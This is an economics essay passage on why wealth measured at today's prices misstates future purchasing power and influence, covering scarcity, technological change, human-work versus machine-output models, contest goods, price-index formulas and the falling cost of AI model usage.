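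Hayek stresses that users of tin don't need to know what made it scarcer, but the cause can matter to someone measuring influence. Suppose a trader owns one tonne out of 100, and buyers spend 26 on tin in total, so a tonne costs 0.26. If half the supply disappears and she keeps her tonne, the price doubles and she owns a fiftieth of the remaining tin. If buyers double their spending instead, the price also doubles, but she still owns only a hundredth. Her wealth is the same in both cases, but she will be stronger after the fall in supply if she later needs to compete with rivals who depend on tin.

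Hayek counts arbitrageurs, who profit from differences between local prices, among the useful people in an economy. Speculators do much the same with differences between present and future prices. Suppose good A is durable, costs nothing to store and earns nothing for its owner, and everyone knows that in ten years the villagers will be rich and a unit of A will sell for 0.74. At 4% interest, 0.74 in ten years is worth about 0.50 today, so no informed owner will sell for less than that. The price rises from 0.26 to about 0.50 while the villagers are still poor. This is the best answer to the objection that prices reflect only present wants. If traders can foresee later wants, the bystander's wealth already includes part of what those wants will be worth to her.

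Discounting limits how far ahead this can work. If the villagers won't become rich for another 27 years, 0.74 discounted at 4% comes to slightly less than 0.26. Even traders with perfect foresight then have no reason to offer more than today's buyers do. Real traders probably look less far ahead. Someone who correctly predicts what people will want in 2226 won't live to sell to them, so she can profit only if other buyers come to share her view while she still owns the asset. A fund manager whose clients can withdraw their money after two bad years may be unable to wait even for a prediction about the next decade to come true.

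If other people care little about the distant future, a patient group can cheaply buy things that matter only then. If the group knows it will need those things, its wealth may understate its long-run influence. But this works only for things that are for sale. Nobody offers grain for delivery in 2226, and many natural assets have no owner who could sell them.

Speculation makes today's prices reflect expected future prices, but those future prices will weight future wants by future wealth, just as today's prices weight present wants by present wealth. A trader who correctly predicts a drought in a poor country therefore can't make money by storing water for people who won't be able to pay for it, unless a government or a charity pays for them.

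Some wants are impossible to foresee. Nobody in 1900 could have bid up uranium ore for nuclear power stations, because scientists didn't discover nuclear fission until 1938. The future wants of an undecided group are similarly hard to foresee, especially if the group is large. Suppose the townspeople, who hold 80% of all wealth, haven't decided whether to eventually spend 10% or 90% of it on A. A unit of A will be worth 0.26 if they choose 10% and 0.90 if they choose 90%. Traders who think the two equally likely will expect an average of 0.58 and bid on that basis today. The townspeople can't learn from this price how useful A will be to them, because the price depends on other people's guesses about a decision the townspeople haven't yet made.

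## How technological change reorders what holdings are worth

A new way of making something can destroy most of the market value of existing stocks without damaging them. Before 1886, aluminium cost more to produce than silver, according to Physics Today's *Hall-Héroult process*. That year, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a cheaper method. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and separated out the metal with an electric current, which cut the cost of production about a hundredfold.

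The Science History Institute's *Paul Héroult and Charles M. Hall* reports that the price of aluminium fell from $12 a pound to $4 in the early 1880s, before Hall's process brought it down to $2. By 1930 it was about 24 cents. A hundred pounds of aluminium was worth $1,200 at $12 a pound and $200 at $2. Its owner could still make as many spoons from it, but could exchange it for only a sixth as much of anything whose price hadn't changed.

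Hall's company grew over the same period, even as aluminium became a worse store of value. The Electrochemical Society records that the company made 50 pounds of aluminium a day when it started in 1888 and 2,000 pounds a day in 1894. Output grew fortyfold, while even by 1930 the price had fallen only to about an eighth of $2, so customers were spending far more on the company's aluminium.

### Price, quantity and spending

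When a good becomes more plentiful, its price falls. Whether total spending on it rises or falls depends on how quickly its marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit, declines. Buyers shift their spending towards whatever gives them more satisfaction per pound, until relative prices match relative marginal utilities. When the quantity of a good doubles, people spend a larger share of their money on it if its marginal utility falls by less than half, and a smaller share if it falls by more.

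*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates the second case with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs a new oasis has more water to sell but slightly lowers the price for everyone. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have many times as much water, but the price has fallen by a larger factor. Their combined income is then lower than at the start, and each owner is less wealthy despite having more oases. Only an owner who wants the water for her own use has clearly gained.

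A good or service can also become more expensive even when people produce it the same way as before. Suppose a worker can produce either one shirt or one haircut an hour, so a haircut costs as much as a shirt. New machines then allow her to make ten shirts an hour, but a haircut still takes an hour. Barbers will leave for the shirt factory unless a haircut pays as much as ten shirts, so its price rises to ten shirts. A trustee with 100 stored shirts could once exchange them for 100 haircuts, but can now get only 10. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, and it affects teaching, nursing and other services in which an hour of work produces about as much as it used to.

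Rising incomes have a separate effect, because people who become richer spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on services. Economists call such preferences non-homothetic. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, notes that farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although Americans eat more. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects explain over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. Even if technology improved equally in every industry, growth would raise the price of things that richer people want and that are hard to produce in larger amounts.

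### A model in which two holders change places

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows both effects with two goods. K is the amount of machine output each person consumes, and L is the amount of human work, such as live music, that people want partly because a human does it. A person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Machine output alone can bring satisfaction close to 10, while human work can add at most 1, so the model doesn't assume a strong taste for human work. An extra unit of machine output adds 10e^−K and an extra unit of human work adds e^−L, so a unit of machine output exchanges for 10e^−K / e^−L = 10e^(L−K) units of human work. Suppose L stays at 1, because there are only so many people to do the work, while K grows as machines multiply.

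| Machine output per person (K) | Human work that one unit of machine output buys | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99% |

If each person spends 1 in total, the market-clearing prices are about 0.1 for machine output and 0.5 for human work when K is 5. When K is 1, they are about 0.91 and 0.09.

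Suppose one holder has a right to one unit of machine output every year, and another has a right to one unit of human work every year. The first is ten times as wealthy as the second when K is 1, but the second is more than five times as wealthy as the first when K is 5. Neither has bought or sold anything, and each still receives what she did before.

Even if the first holder lets her machines multiply along with everyone else's, she ends up slightly poorer than the second holder. When K is 5, she has five units of machine output, but these are worth only 0.92 units of human work. She has earned a 400% return measured in machine output but lost 91% measured in human work. Trammell makes the same point in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), a podcast discussion. If each robot can turn into 100 robots within a year, the interest rate in robots is about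 10,000%, but the rate in ballet performances may be far lower because the price of robots is falling. Many growth models can't show this because they assume that a new machine always costs the same amount of consumption.

Whether she is better off depends on what she decides to do. She can have five times as much machine output as before, but less than a tenth as much human work. Her wants may also depend on how rich she becomes. Trammell calculates that, at the prices for K = 5, a person with less than about 38% of the average budget buys only machine output, while someone with an enormous budget spends about five-sixths of it on human work. Even if she were certain that her tastes matched this formula, she couldn't list the goods she would want without knowing how much money she would have.

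### Goods that people want from other people

The model's prediction that human work will come to dominate spending assumes that people will tire of everything machines can make and that nothing except human work will stay scarce. Economists disagree about how far either assumption will hold when AI can do most jobs.

Imas expects demand to move to what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and childcare, as well as art and live performance. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began to hire more baristas per shop. The company's chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. Only the notes need a human, so the example is weaker evidence than it first appears.

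In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. In Imas's later study with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but that of an AI-generated print by only 21%. Imas argues that people don't easily tire of having what others can't, and that human work will supply much of this exclusivity because AI products seem endlessly reproducible.

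Bids for prints can't show how much of their income people would spend on human nurses if robots were as good and almost free. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational or how strongly people would resist a substitute. His claim is also more modest than the model's result. He accepts that workers' share of income may fall, and argues only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy.

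### Other things that could stay scarce

Trammell doubts that human work will keep a large share in the long run, because many other things may also stay scarce. Natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets are all limited, and a company with a patent can deliberately keep its product scarce. These goods account for little spending now, but so do performers. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

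Time is limited too, and Trammell changes his model to include it. Let L now be the fraction of a person's time that she spends with human services, and let N stand for the quality of what machines offer:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L.

Moving one unit of time from machines to human services adds 1 and gives up N(1 − e^−K). If N is 2 and K is 0.5, that unit is worth about 0.79 with machines, so she spends all her time with people. If K rises to 5, it is worth about 1.99 with machines, and she wouldn't attend a human concert even if the ticket were free. More machine output made human work relatively more valuable in the first model, but it makes human work worthless in this one. A trustee who held only rights to human services would be rich if the first model were right, but those rights would be worthless if the second were.

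Neither formula allows for new goods. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that, as horses, cheese and yurts became plentiful, people would eventually spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, mainly because they can now buy cars, telephones and many other new goods that no number of horses could replace.

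He finds the same pattern in soft drinks. If 7Up and Coke were the only two, and 7Up became more plentiful while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, people would eventually spend a growing share of their soda money on Coke. But the original Coca-Cola fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, because the company could limit its own supply but couldn't stop rivals from inventing drinks that some customers liked as much. Sales of Coke may still have grown. If so, an owner who wanted to buy things with her profits gained, while one who needed to outspend other soda companies lost ground.

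New uses can also reverse a fall in price. The number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold, yet computing has taken a shrinking share of total spending, and Trammell joked to Patel that "every 18 months, the value of computation halves". But Patel pointed out that renting an H100, an AI chip, costs more than it did three years earlier, even though better chips now exist. More capable AI programs have given people more valuable things to do with the same chip.

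### What the American labour share shows

In the United States, rising incomes and new technology have had opposite effects on labour's share of national income. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) uses household spending data to show that households with higher incomes spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services, so growth should raise labour's share. Machinery has also become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which could have reduced the share going to its owners. Yet on Hubmer's account, labour's share fell because firms found new uses for equipment faster than richer households shifted their spending towards labour-intensive products.

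Imas concludes that labour's total share of income can fall while demand for relational services grows. He also told Patel that some of the apparent fall may come from changes in accounting, and mentioned research that finds no fall when the accounting method is held constant. If so, new technology hasn't clearly been reducing labour's share in recent decades.

Imas also takes the very rich, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, as a sign of what everyone may want later. Trammell objected, in a comment under Imas's essay, that the rich of one period are a poor guide to the ordinary consumers of a later one. Someone in medieval England with forty times the average income probably spent much of it on personal service. An American with an average income today can buy many things that didn't exist then, and so may spend it quite differently. This is a serious objection to any forecast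 based on what rich people buy now, though it doesn't show that future inventions will draw spending away from human work as past ones did.

Future prices also depend on whose wants will count, which is equally uncertain. Trammell argues that people who never tire of owning more capital will save more than others and eventually hold most of the wealth. A few of them could keep machines valuable after everyone else had enough. Imas replied that rich industrialists have mostly wanted to be admired, that they built libraries, and that death ended their accumulation. Patel wondered whether much longer lives, or trusts that keep accumulating, would remove that limit.

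### Contest goods

Some goods stay valuable because people use them to compete. Trammell calls something a contest good if what matters to its owner is how much she has relative to others. His examples include weapons, hacking and cybersecurity, lawyers, marketing, beauty products, and religious or political persuasion. If two sides in a lawsuit each hire twice as many lawyers, neither necessarily improves its chances.

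Suppose a person's benefit from a contest good depends on her share of the total, c/C, where c is her amount and C is everyone's combined amount. If she is small compared with the whole market, an extra unit raises her share by about 1/C. When everyone's amount doubles, her share stays the same, but an extra unit raises it by only half as much. The price therefore halves, and total spending on the good stays the same.

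Suppose a group owns 10 of 100 units, each worth 1, and keeps them while the total grows to 1,000 and the price falls to 0.1. Its share of the units falls from 10% to 1%, and the market value of its holding falls from 10 to 1. In this example, market value falls in exact proportion to the group's competitive strength.

In other contests, a group's wealth doesn't track its chance of winning. Trammell suggests that once armies are very large, luck may matter so little that the larger force almost always wins. An extra unit then stays as valuable as before, so its price need not fall. The group's 10 units are still worth 10 when the total reaches 1,000, although it has only 1% of the weapons and would almost certainly lose a war. In lawsuits, the price of lawyers may instead fall faster than their numbers rise, because once both sides have hired enough good ones, the evidence mostly decides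 the case and more lawyers add little. If a group kept the same legal team, its wealth would shrink by more than its chances in court.

These goods are especially important to anyone who wants to shape the long-run future. Trammell told Patel that people may accumulate wealth because they are in an arms race over "what society looks like and what people believe". If AI makes persuasion a thousand times cheaper, a group can buy a thousand times as much of it with the same money, but so can every rival. Cheaper advertising may therefore do nothing to help a group win an election, whereas cheaper food helps a group feed people however much food others buy.

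### Whether capital will matter more after AGI

The same problem arises in a dispute about saving before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do. L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that money will buy results more easily than it does now. An investor today may struggle to find and hire an exceptional scientist, but after AGI anyone with enough computing power could run copies of an exceptional AI scientist. Most people would lose the influence that comes from others needing their work.

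One commenter accepted that AI will replace labour but predicted that capital would become "a useless category", because value would move to whatever limited production next, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. L Rudolf L answered that chip factories and power stations are capital. The commenter replied that ice cream vans are capital too, and that owning one is very different from owning a rare earth refinery. The two positions are compatible, since capital as a whole could gain greatly while most kinds lost value. But an owner needs to know which kinds will gain, and she can't learn that from a total at today's prices.

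In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel compare the median American house with more than 400 acres of Montana grazing land, which cost about the same. Solar panels and robot factories might one day need the land, but much of the house's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which they expect to matter less. If Imas is right that people will still want to be served by other people, a house in a lively city may do much better than Trammell and Patel expect. The forecast is important for the poorest half of Americans, since housing makes up about half their wealth.

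Trammell and Patel expect shares in AI companies and other firms to gain value, and think that capital will eventually receive nearly all income. But a review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States, so extra machines soon become less useful. Those estimates come from economies in which machines still needed workers, and Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove that limit. If they are right, the estimates are a poor guide to how quickly machines will lose value as they multiply.

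Other comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* disagree about how much extra wealth will matter to its owner. One commenter asks what a person could do with a planet that she couldn't do with half of one, and concludes that saving for personal comfort has little point if everyone becomes extremely rich. Others answer that money would still matter greatly to someone whose goals grow with the resources available, such as living longer or filling more galaxies with happy beings. Trammell's model can be extended to include such a goal by assuming that a unit of machine output can support a happy artificial mind and that each additional mind is as valuable as the last. A buyer with this goal never has enough machine output. The fall in the price of machine output that impoverished its owner would greatly benefit a holder of human work who adopted this goal, because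 she could exchange each unit of human work for about 5.5 units of machine output instead of a tenth of one.

Owners may also lose what they have. A commenter on *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* expects capital to matter more but compares its current owners to nobles whose property others could take through complicated laws as well as by force.

### Unknown prices and unknown goals

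Ordinary investors also face uncertain prices, but they usually know roughly what they are saving for, such as care in old age, and can compare investments by how much of it each is likely to buy. An undecided holder has no such measure, so her problem differs from theirs even if she can estimate the probabilities of future prices perfectly.

Suppose a unit of machine output now exchanges for ten units of human work. One trustee has a right to one unit of machine output, and another has a right to ten units of human work, so they are equally wealthy. Two futures are equally likely. In the first, machine output becomes plentiful and a unit of it exchanges for 0.18 units of human work. In the second, people lose interest in human work and a unit of machine output exchanges for 100 units of it.

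| What each trustee can obtain | First future | Second future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine output, starting with 1 of machine output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine output, starting with 10 of human work | 55 | 0.1 | 27 |
| Human work, starting with 1 of machine output | 0.18 | 100 | 50 |
| Human work, starting with 10 of human work | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The right to human work is more useful for both goals in the first future, while the right to machine output is more useful for both in the second. The two holdings are worth the same at today's prices, but they will stay equal only if relative prices do not change. Using a total at today's prices to measure stored influence therefore assumes that relative prices will stay the same.

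A trustee who doesn't know which future is coming, but will want human work, can hold it and be certain of ten units, or hold machine output and take a gamble that averages 50. If she will want machine output instead, machine output is the safe holding and human work is the gamble with the higher average. If she hasn't chosen between these goals, she can't say which holding is safe or which has the higher expected return, so she can't choose between them whether she is cautious or bold. Dividing her wealth between the two would limit her losses, but her eventual goal may require a good that nobody has invented yet, which she couldn't store.

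## Why no price index settles how much purchasing power has changed

People usually correct for inflation when they judge whether they have grown richer. They divide the later sum of money by a price index, a single number that summarises changes in a set of prices, each given a weight. If a trustee's money doubles while the index rises by half, her real wealth has grown by a third. This method is exact when all prices rise in the same proportion, because the weights then make no difference.

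Correcting for inflation doesn't affect comparisons between holders at a single date. If humans hold 99% of all wealth and an unaligned AI holds 1%, dividing both sums by the same index leaves their shares unchanged. The correction does matter when a holder compares her own wealth at two dates, as trustees must while they wait to choose a purpose for the money.

### Two baskets

Suppose a person's money grows from 100 to 200 while the price of good A falls from 1 to 0.1 and the price of good B rises from 1 to 5. To build a price index, she needs a basket, which is a fixed list of goods and quantities that she prices at both dates.

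| Basket | Cost at first | Cost later | Price index | Baskets that 200 buys later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of A and 10 of B | 100 | 59 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 10 of A and 90 of B | 100 | 451 | 4.51 | 0.44 |

Her original 100 bought one of either basket. Measured by the first basket, she is now about 3.4 times richer, but measured by the second, she has less than half her former purchasing power. If A is computing and B is land, she can now run far more simulations but restore much less forest.

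Among baskets of 100 units, those with more than about 61 units of A show a gain and the rest show a loss. The index can take any value from 0.1, for a basket of only A, to 5, for one of only B. Her money would have to grow at least fivefold for every basket to show a gain, which is also the condition for her later budget set to contain the earlier one.

### What each formula holds fixed

Statisticians usually avoid inventing a basket and take one from what people buy. Write p and q for the prices and quantities at the earlier date, and p′ and q′ for those at the later date. The Laspeyres index holds the earlier purchases fixed, and the Paasche index holds the later purchases fixed:

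Laspeyres = p′·q / p·q

Paasche = p′·q′ / p·q′.

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, √(Laspeyres × Paasche). The Törnqvist index uses shares of spending in place of quantities. If s₁ and s₁′ are the shares that go to good 1 at the two dates, then

ln(Törnqvist) = ½(s₁ + s₁′) ln(p₁′/p₁) + ½(s₂ + s₂′) ln(p₂′/p₂) + …

It therefore holds fixed the average of the earlier and later shares.

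Suppose the holder always spends half her money on each good. She buys 50 of A and 50 of B at first, and 1,000 of A and 20 of B later.

| Index | Value | Her 200 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 2.55 | 78 |
| Paasche | 0.196 | 1,020 |
| Fisher | 0.707 | 283 |
| Törnqvist | 0.707 | 283 |

By the Laspeyres index, her purchasing power has fallen by more than a fifth from its original 100, but by the Paasche index it is ten times what it was. The Laspeyres index is calculated with 50 units of B at 5 each, although she now buys only 20 because the price has risen. The Paasche index is calculated as if she would once have paid 1 each for 1,000 units of A, although she bought that many only because they had become so cheap.

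### The cost of staying equally well off

In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs proposed an index that allows for such switching. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, sets out the theory. Let C(u, p) be the least money that lets a person reach a level of satisfaction u at prices p. The true cost-of-living index is

C(u, p′) / C(u, p).

A true cost-of-living index holds satisfaction fixed and lets the basket change. The Laspeyres index can't be lower than the true index for the earlier level of satisfaction, because a person could buy her old basket and may find a cheaper one that suits her equally well. By similar reasoning, the Paasche index can't be higher than the true index for the later level.

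For the holder who spends half her money on each good, the true index is 0.707. She needs only 70.7 at the later prices to be as satisfied as she was with 100 at the earlier prices. The Fisher and Törnqvist formulas give the same figure using only the prices and her purchases. Diewert calls such formulas superlative, meaning that each is exactly right for some family of preferences flexible enough to approximate many others.

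The true index still depends on a particular set of wants. Suppose three people's money holdings each rise from 100 to 200, and each person always spends a fixed share of her money on A.

| Share spent on A | True index | Her 200 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.148 | about 1,350 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 283 |
| 10% | 3.38 | 59 |

Letting the holders switch between goods widens the gap between the extremes. The holder who mostly wants A becomes 13.5 times richer, compared with 3.4 times with a fixed basket, while the holder who mostly wants B still loses about two-fifths of her purchasing power.

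Even a person whose wants never change may have more than one true index, because C depends on u. Konüs and his colleague Byushgens showed in 1926 that the index is the same at every standard of living if preferences are homothetic, meaning that rich and poor people who face the same prices divide their spending in the same proportions. The cost of satisfaction then equals u multiplied by the cost of one unit of it, so u cancels out of the index. Conversely, if the index is the same at every standard of living, the cost of satisfaction must be the product of a factor that depends on u and a factor that depends on prices, which only homothetic preferences allow. Diewert credits this branch of the theory to the economist Ronald Shephard and to Samuelson and Swamy (1974), in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*.

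A charity that must rent 20 units of land (B) before it can do anything might spend the rest of its money on vaccines (A). With 100 at the earlier prices, it rents the land and buys 80 vaccines. With 200 at the later prices, it rents the land for 100 and buys 1,000 vaccines. Its original programme cost 100 at the earlier prices and costs 108 at the later ones, so by that standard the charity is 85% richer. Its later programme would have cost 1,020 at the earlier prices and now costs 200, so by that standard it is about ten times as rich. For a smaller charity that needed the same land and could afford only ten vaccines, costs would more than triple, from 30 to 101.

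Diewert acknowledges that homothetic preferences conflict with the evidence, but thinks they are probably an acceptable approximation within narrower groups of goods. Because the choice of index depends on living standards, someone who gathers resources in order to act later on a much larger scale faces a circular problem. She must know how rich she will be before she can choose an index to measure how rich she is becoming.

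### Indices that depend on the route

A basket from 1925 is a poor guide to what people buy today, so statistics offices often update the weights every year and multiply the yearly changes together. This produces a chained index. If they could update the weights at every moment, they would have a Divisia index, in which

d ln P = s₁ d ln p₁ + s₂ d ln p₂ + …

Each small change in a price counts in proportion to the share of spending that goes to the good at that moment.

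In *Welfare and Output with Taste Shocks and Income Effects*, Baqaee and Burstein (2021) state that such an index measures wellbeing only if demand is stable and preferences are homothetic. In that case, the spending shares are the slopes of a single function of prices, and the total change depends only on the starting and final prices. If tastes change, or if people divide their spending differently as they become richer, the total can also depend on the order in which the changes happened.

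Suppose people begin by spending 90% of their money on A and later come to spend 90% of it on B. The price of A again falls from 1 to 0.1, and the price of B rises from 1 to 5. If A becomes cheap before tastes change and B becomes expensive afterwards, the chained index is 0.1^0.9 × 5^0.9, or about 0.54. If B becomes expensive before tastes change and A becomes cheap afterwards, the index is 5^0.1 × 0.1^0.1, or about 0.93. Both histories have the same starting and ending prices and tastes, but a holder with 200 has a corrected wealth of about 373 after the first and 214 after the second.

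The difficulty is plainer when prices and tastes return to where they began. Suppose that after the first history, A returns to its old price while people still mostly want B, then tastes return to A, and finally B returns to its old price. Every price and taste is now back where it began, but the index has fallen to 0.57. Someone who held 100 in cash throughout would appear to have the purchasing power that 174 had at the start.

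### When tastes change

When tastes change, a chained index doesn't measure any one person's cost of living. In the example, the true index is 0.148 for someone with the earlier tastes and 3.38 for someone with the later tastes, so figures such as 0.54 and 0.93 are far from both. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, find the same kind of error in practice. Standard chained indices understate inflation for people with today's tastes. During the Covid-19 recession, when people's wants shifted suddenly, chained figures for real consumption and real GDP became unreliable measures of wellbeing or production.

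Over longer periods, they find that Baumol's cost disease is twice as important for wellbeing if people moved to services because they grew richer or their tastes changed than if they moved only in response to relative prices. A simple case suggests why. Suppose services rise steadily from 40% to 80% of spending while becoming relatively more expensive. A chained index gives them an average weight of about 60%, which is 20 points above their starting share. For a person who wants what people want at the end of the period, the right weight is 80% throughout, which is 40 points above that share. The chained weights would be correct if people had moved to services only in response to relative prices.

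In an earlier version of the paper, Baqaee and Burstein show that the calculation requires only spending shares and information about how readily people substitute one good for another, with no separate estimate of how tastes changed. A group that has settled on a purpose could therefore look back and work out how its power to serve that purpose had changed, but it can't do this while still undecided because it has no final tastes to use.

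Redding and Weinstein (2020), in *Measuring Aggregate Price Indices with Taste Shocks*, try to include changes in taste in the price index. They treat a stronger taste for a product as equivalent to a fall in its price, since each pound spent on it now brings more satisfaction. A conventional index leaves out this gain and so overstates the rise in the cost of living, an error they call taste-shock bias.

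The method has to compare a person's satisfaction before and after her wants change, but her purchases don't give enough information to do that. Suppose the prices of A and B both stay at 1, and a person moves from spending half her money on each to spending 80% on A. In a simple version of the preferences that Redding and Weinstein use, a unit of satisfaction costs 1/(a/p₁ + b/p₂), where a and b are the strengths of her tastes for A and B. Both strengths are 1 at first, so a unit costs 0.5. Her new spending shows that a has become four times b, but not how large either is. If a is 2 and b is 0.5, a unit costs 0.4, and her cost of living has fallen by 20%. If a is 1.6 and b is 0.4, a unit still costs 0.5. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, it costs 0.8, a rise of 60%. All three cases fit her purchases, so the answer depends on a rule for setting the overall strength of her tastes.

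Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early account of this research, predicted that the work would be brilliant but called its foundations "built on sand" because of what it assumes about taste changes. The assumption may be tolerable when shoppers switch coffee brands, but when a charity switches from curing malaria to preserving languages, no purchase can show how many cures are worth as much as one preserved language.

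### Goods that did not exist before

An index compares prices at two dates, but a new product has no earlier price. The economist John Hicks proposed using the product's reservation price, which Diewert explains is a price just high enough that nobody buys it. Nobody bought the product before it existed, so a statistician can treat it as having been on sale at its reservation price and count its arrival as a price cut. Jerry Hausman applied this idea to a new variety of breakfast cereal, using sales data to estimate how much shoppers gained from the extra choice.

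The estimated gain from a new product depends heavily on how much people would buy at prices nobody has observed. Suppose a family buys 10 boxes of a new cereal at £4 a box, and would buy about a quarter of a box less if the price rose by 10p. If its purchases kept falling at that rate, they would reach zero at £8, and the family's gain from the cereal would be the area of a triangle, ½ × 10 × £4, or £20. If the family would instead always spend £40 on the cereal, whatever the price, it would respond to a small rise from £4 in almost the same way. But no price would be high enough to stop it buying, so its calculated gain would have no upper limit. An infinite gain from a cereal is implausible, but sales at prices near £4 aren't enough to determine the true figure.

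For an undecided holder, the range of possible answers is as wide for real goods as for this imaginary cereal. A new vaccine makes no difference to a goal that doesn't need it, but it may make a fortune that was previously useless for eradicating the disease large enough to do so.

The prices of existing goods can also fail to reflect changes in what people get from them. William Nordhaus compared the prices of lamps and fuels with the price of the light they produced. A better lamp can cost more but make each hour of reading cheaper. An index that counts only the lamp's higher price records inflation, even though light, which is what the household wants, has become cheaper. To avoid this error, a statistician has to decide what the buyer wanted the lamp for.

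### What a dollar of AI buys

AI services now present the same difficulty. Companies charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. The research organisation Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match an earlier model's score on a standard test. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53%. Epoch AI estimates that the price of GPT-4's performance on these questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the yearly fall for other tests and scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

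But customers want answers more than tokens, and newer models often write far more tokens while they reason. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but a task takes twenty times as many, the cost of the task doubles. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They say their results differ from Epoch AI's partly because they counted tokens, and partly because they studied a later period and many more models.

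A later report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, also counted the tokens that models used. Its main estimate is that prices fell 13-fold a year, with faster falls for mathematics than for games, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The method assumes that users always switch to the cheapest adequate model, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, and the researchers warn that the results can reasonably be averaged in several ways.

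*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two methods that statisticians use to measure price changes in products that improve quickly. A matched-model index follows the price of each AI model for as long as it stays on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by 7% a year. A hedonic index uses the statistical relation between price and quality to estimate how the price of a given quality has changed. With quality estimated from benchmark scores, the price per token at a given quality fell by about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index misses most of this decline because companies rarely cut the prices of old models and instead release better ones at similar prices.

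The hedonic result depends on how far apart the benchmarks place good and bad models. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks anchoring the scale might be unreliable, possibly because some models had seen the questions during training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one treatment of measurement error it reduced the estimated fall in price from 59% to 32% a year. People can therefore agree about which of two models is better and still disagree about how much more a buyer now gets for her money.

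Zhu could not establish any trend in the price of a completed task. One series begins in April 2025 and rises by 36% a year, another begins in September 2025 and rises by 120%, and a third begins in March 2026 and falls by 38%. The series also use slightly different methods, and each has a margin of error wide enough to include no change. Zhu had only one set of measurements of how many tokens each model needs for a task, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months as well. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

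Better records of token use would settle some of these disagreements, but others would remain because the measures serve different purposes. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while any fixed level of performance became cheaper. Suppose a group's money doubles in a year when the cost of last year's performance falls to a seventh and the cost of running the best model rises fivefold. If the group wants to translate a library, and last year's models are good enough, it can translate 14 times as much. If it needs the best model to compete with rivals who will also have it, it can run that model for only two-fifths as long as it could run the best model a year earlier.

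### Whether an index is good enough

Governments use price indices to adjust pensions and taxes every year, and few economists think they should stop. Diewert accepts that real households may not have consistent preferences, but defends index numbers as imperfect measures that economists and policy makers value. He also shows that the Fisher and Törnqvist indices give nearly the same result when prices and quantities haven't changed much, so the choice between them usually matters little in practice.

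This defence is sound when tastes are stable and price changes are modest. If A rises by 2% in a year and B by 5%, the basket of 90 A and 10 B costs 2.3% more and the basket of 10 A and 90 B costs 4.7% more. A government that chooses the wrong basket will make a pension a couple of per cent too large or too small. If the same rates continue for thirty years, the first basket will cost about twice its original price and the second about four times.

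Large price changes can also make the formulas give different results. If prices move from (1, 1) to (0.1, 5), the Törnqvist index for the holder who always spends 90% of her money on A is 0.148, which is exactly right for her. The Fisher index is 0.256, which would make her look 7.8 times richer when she is really 13.5 times richer.

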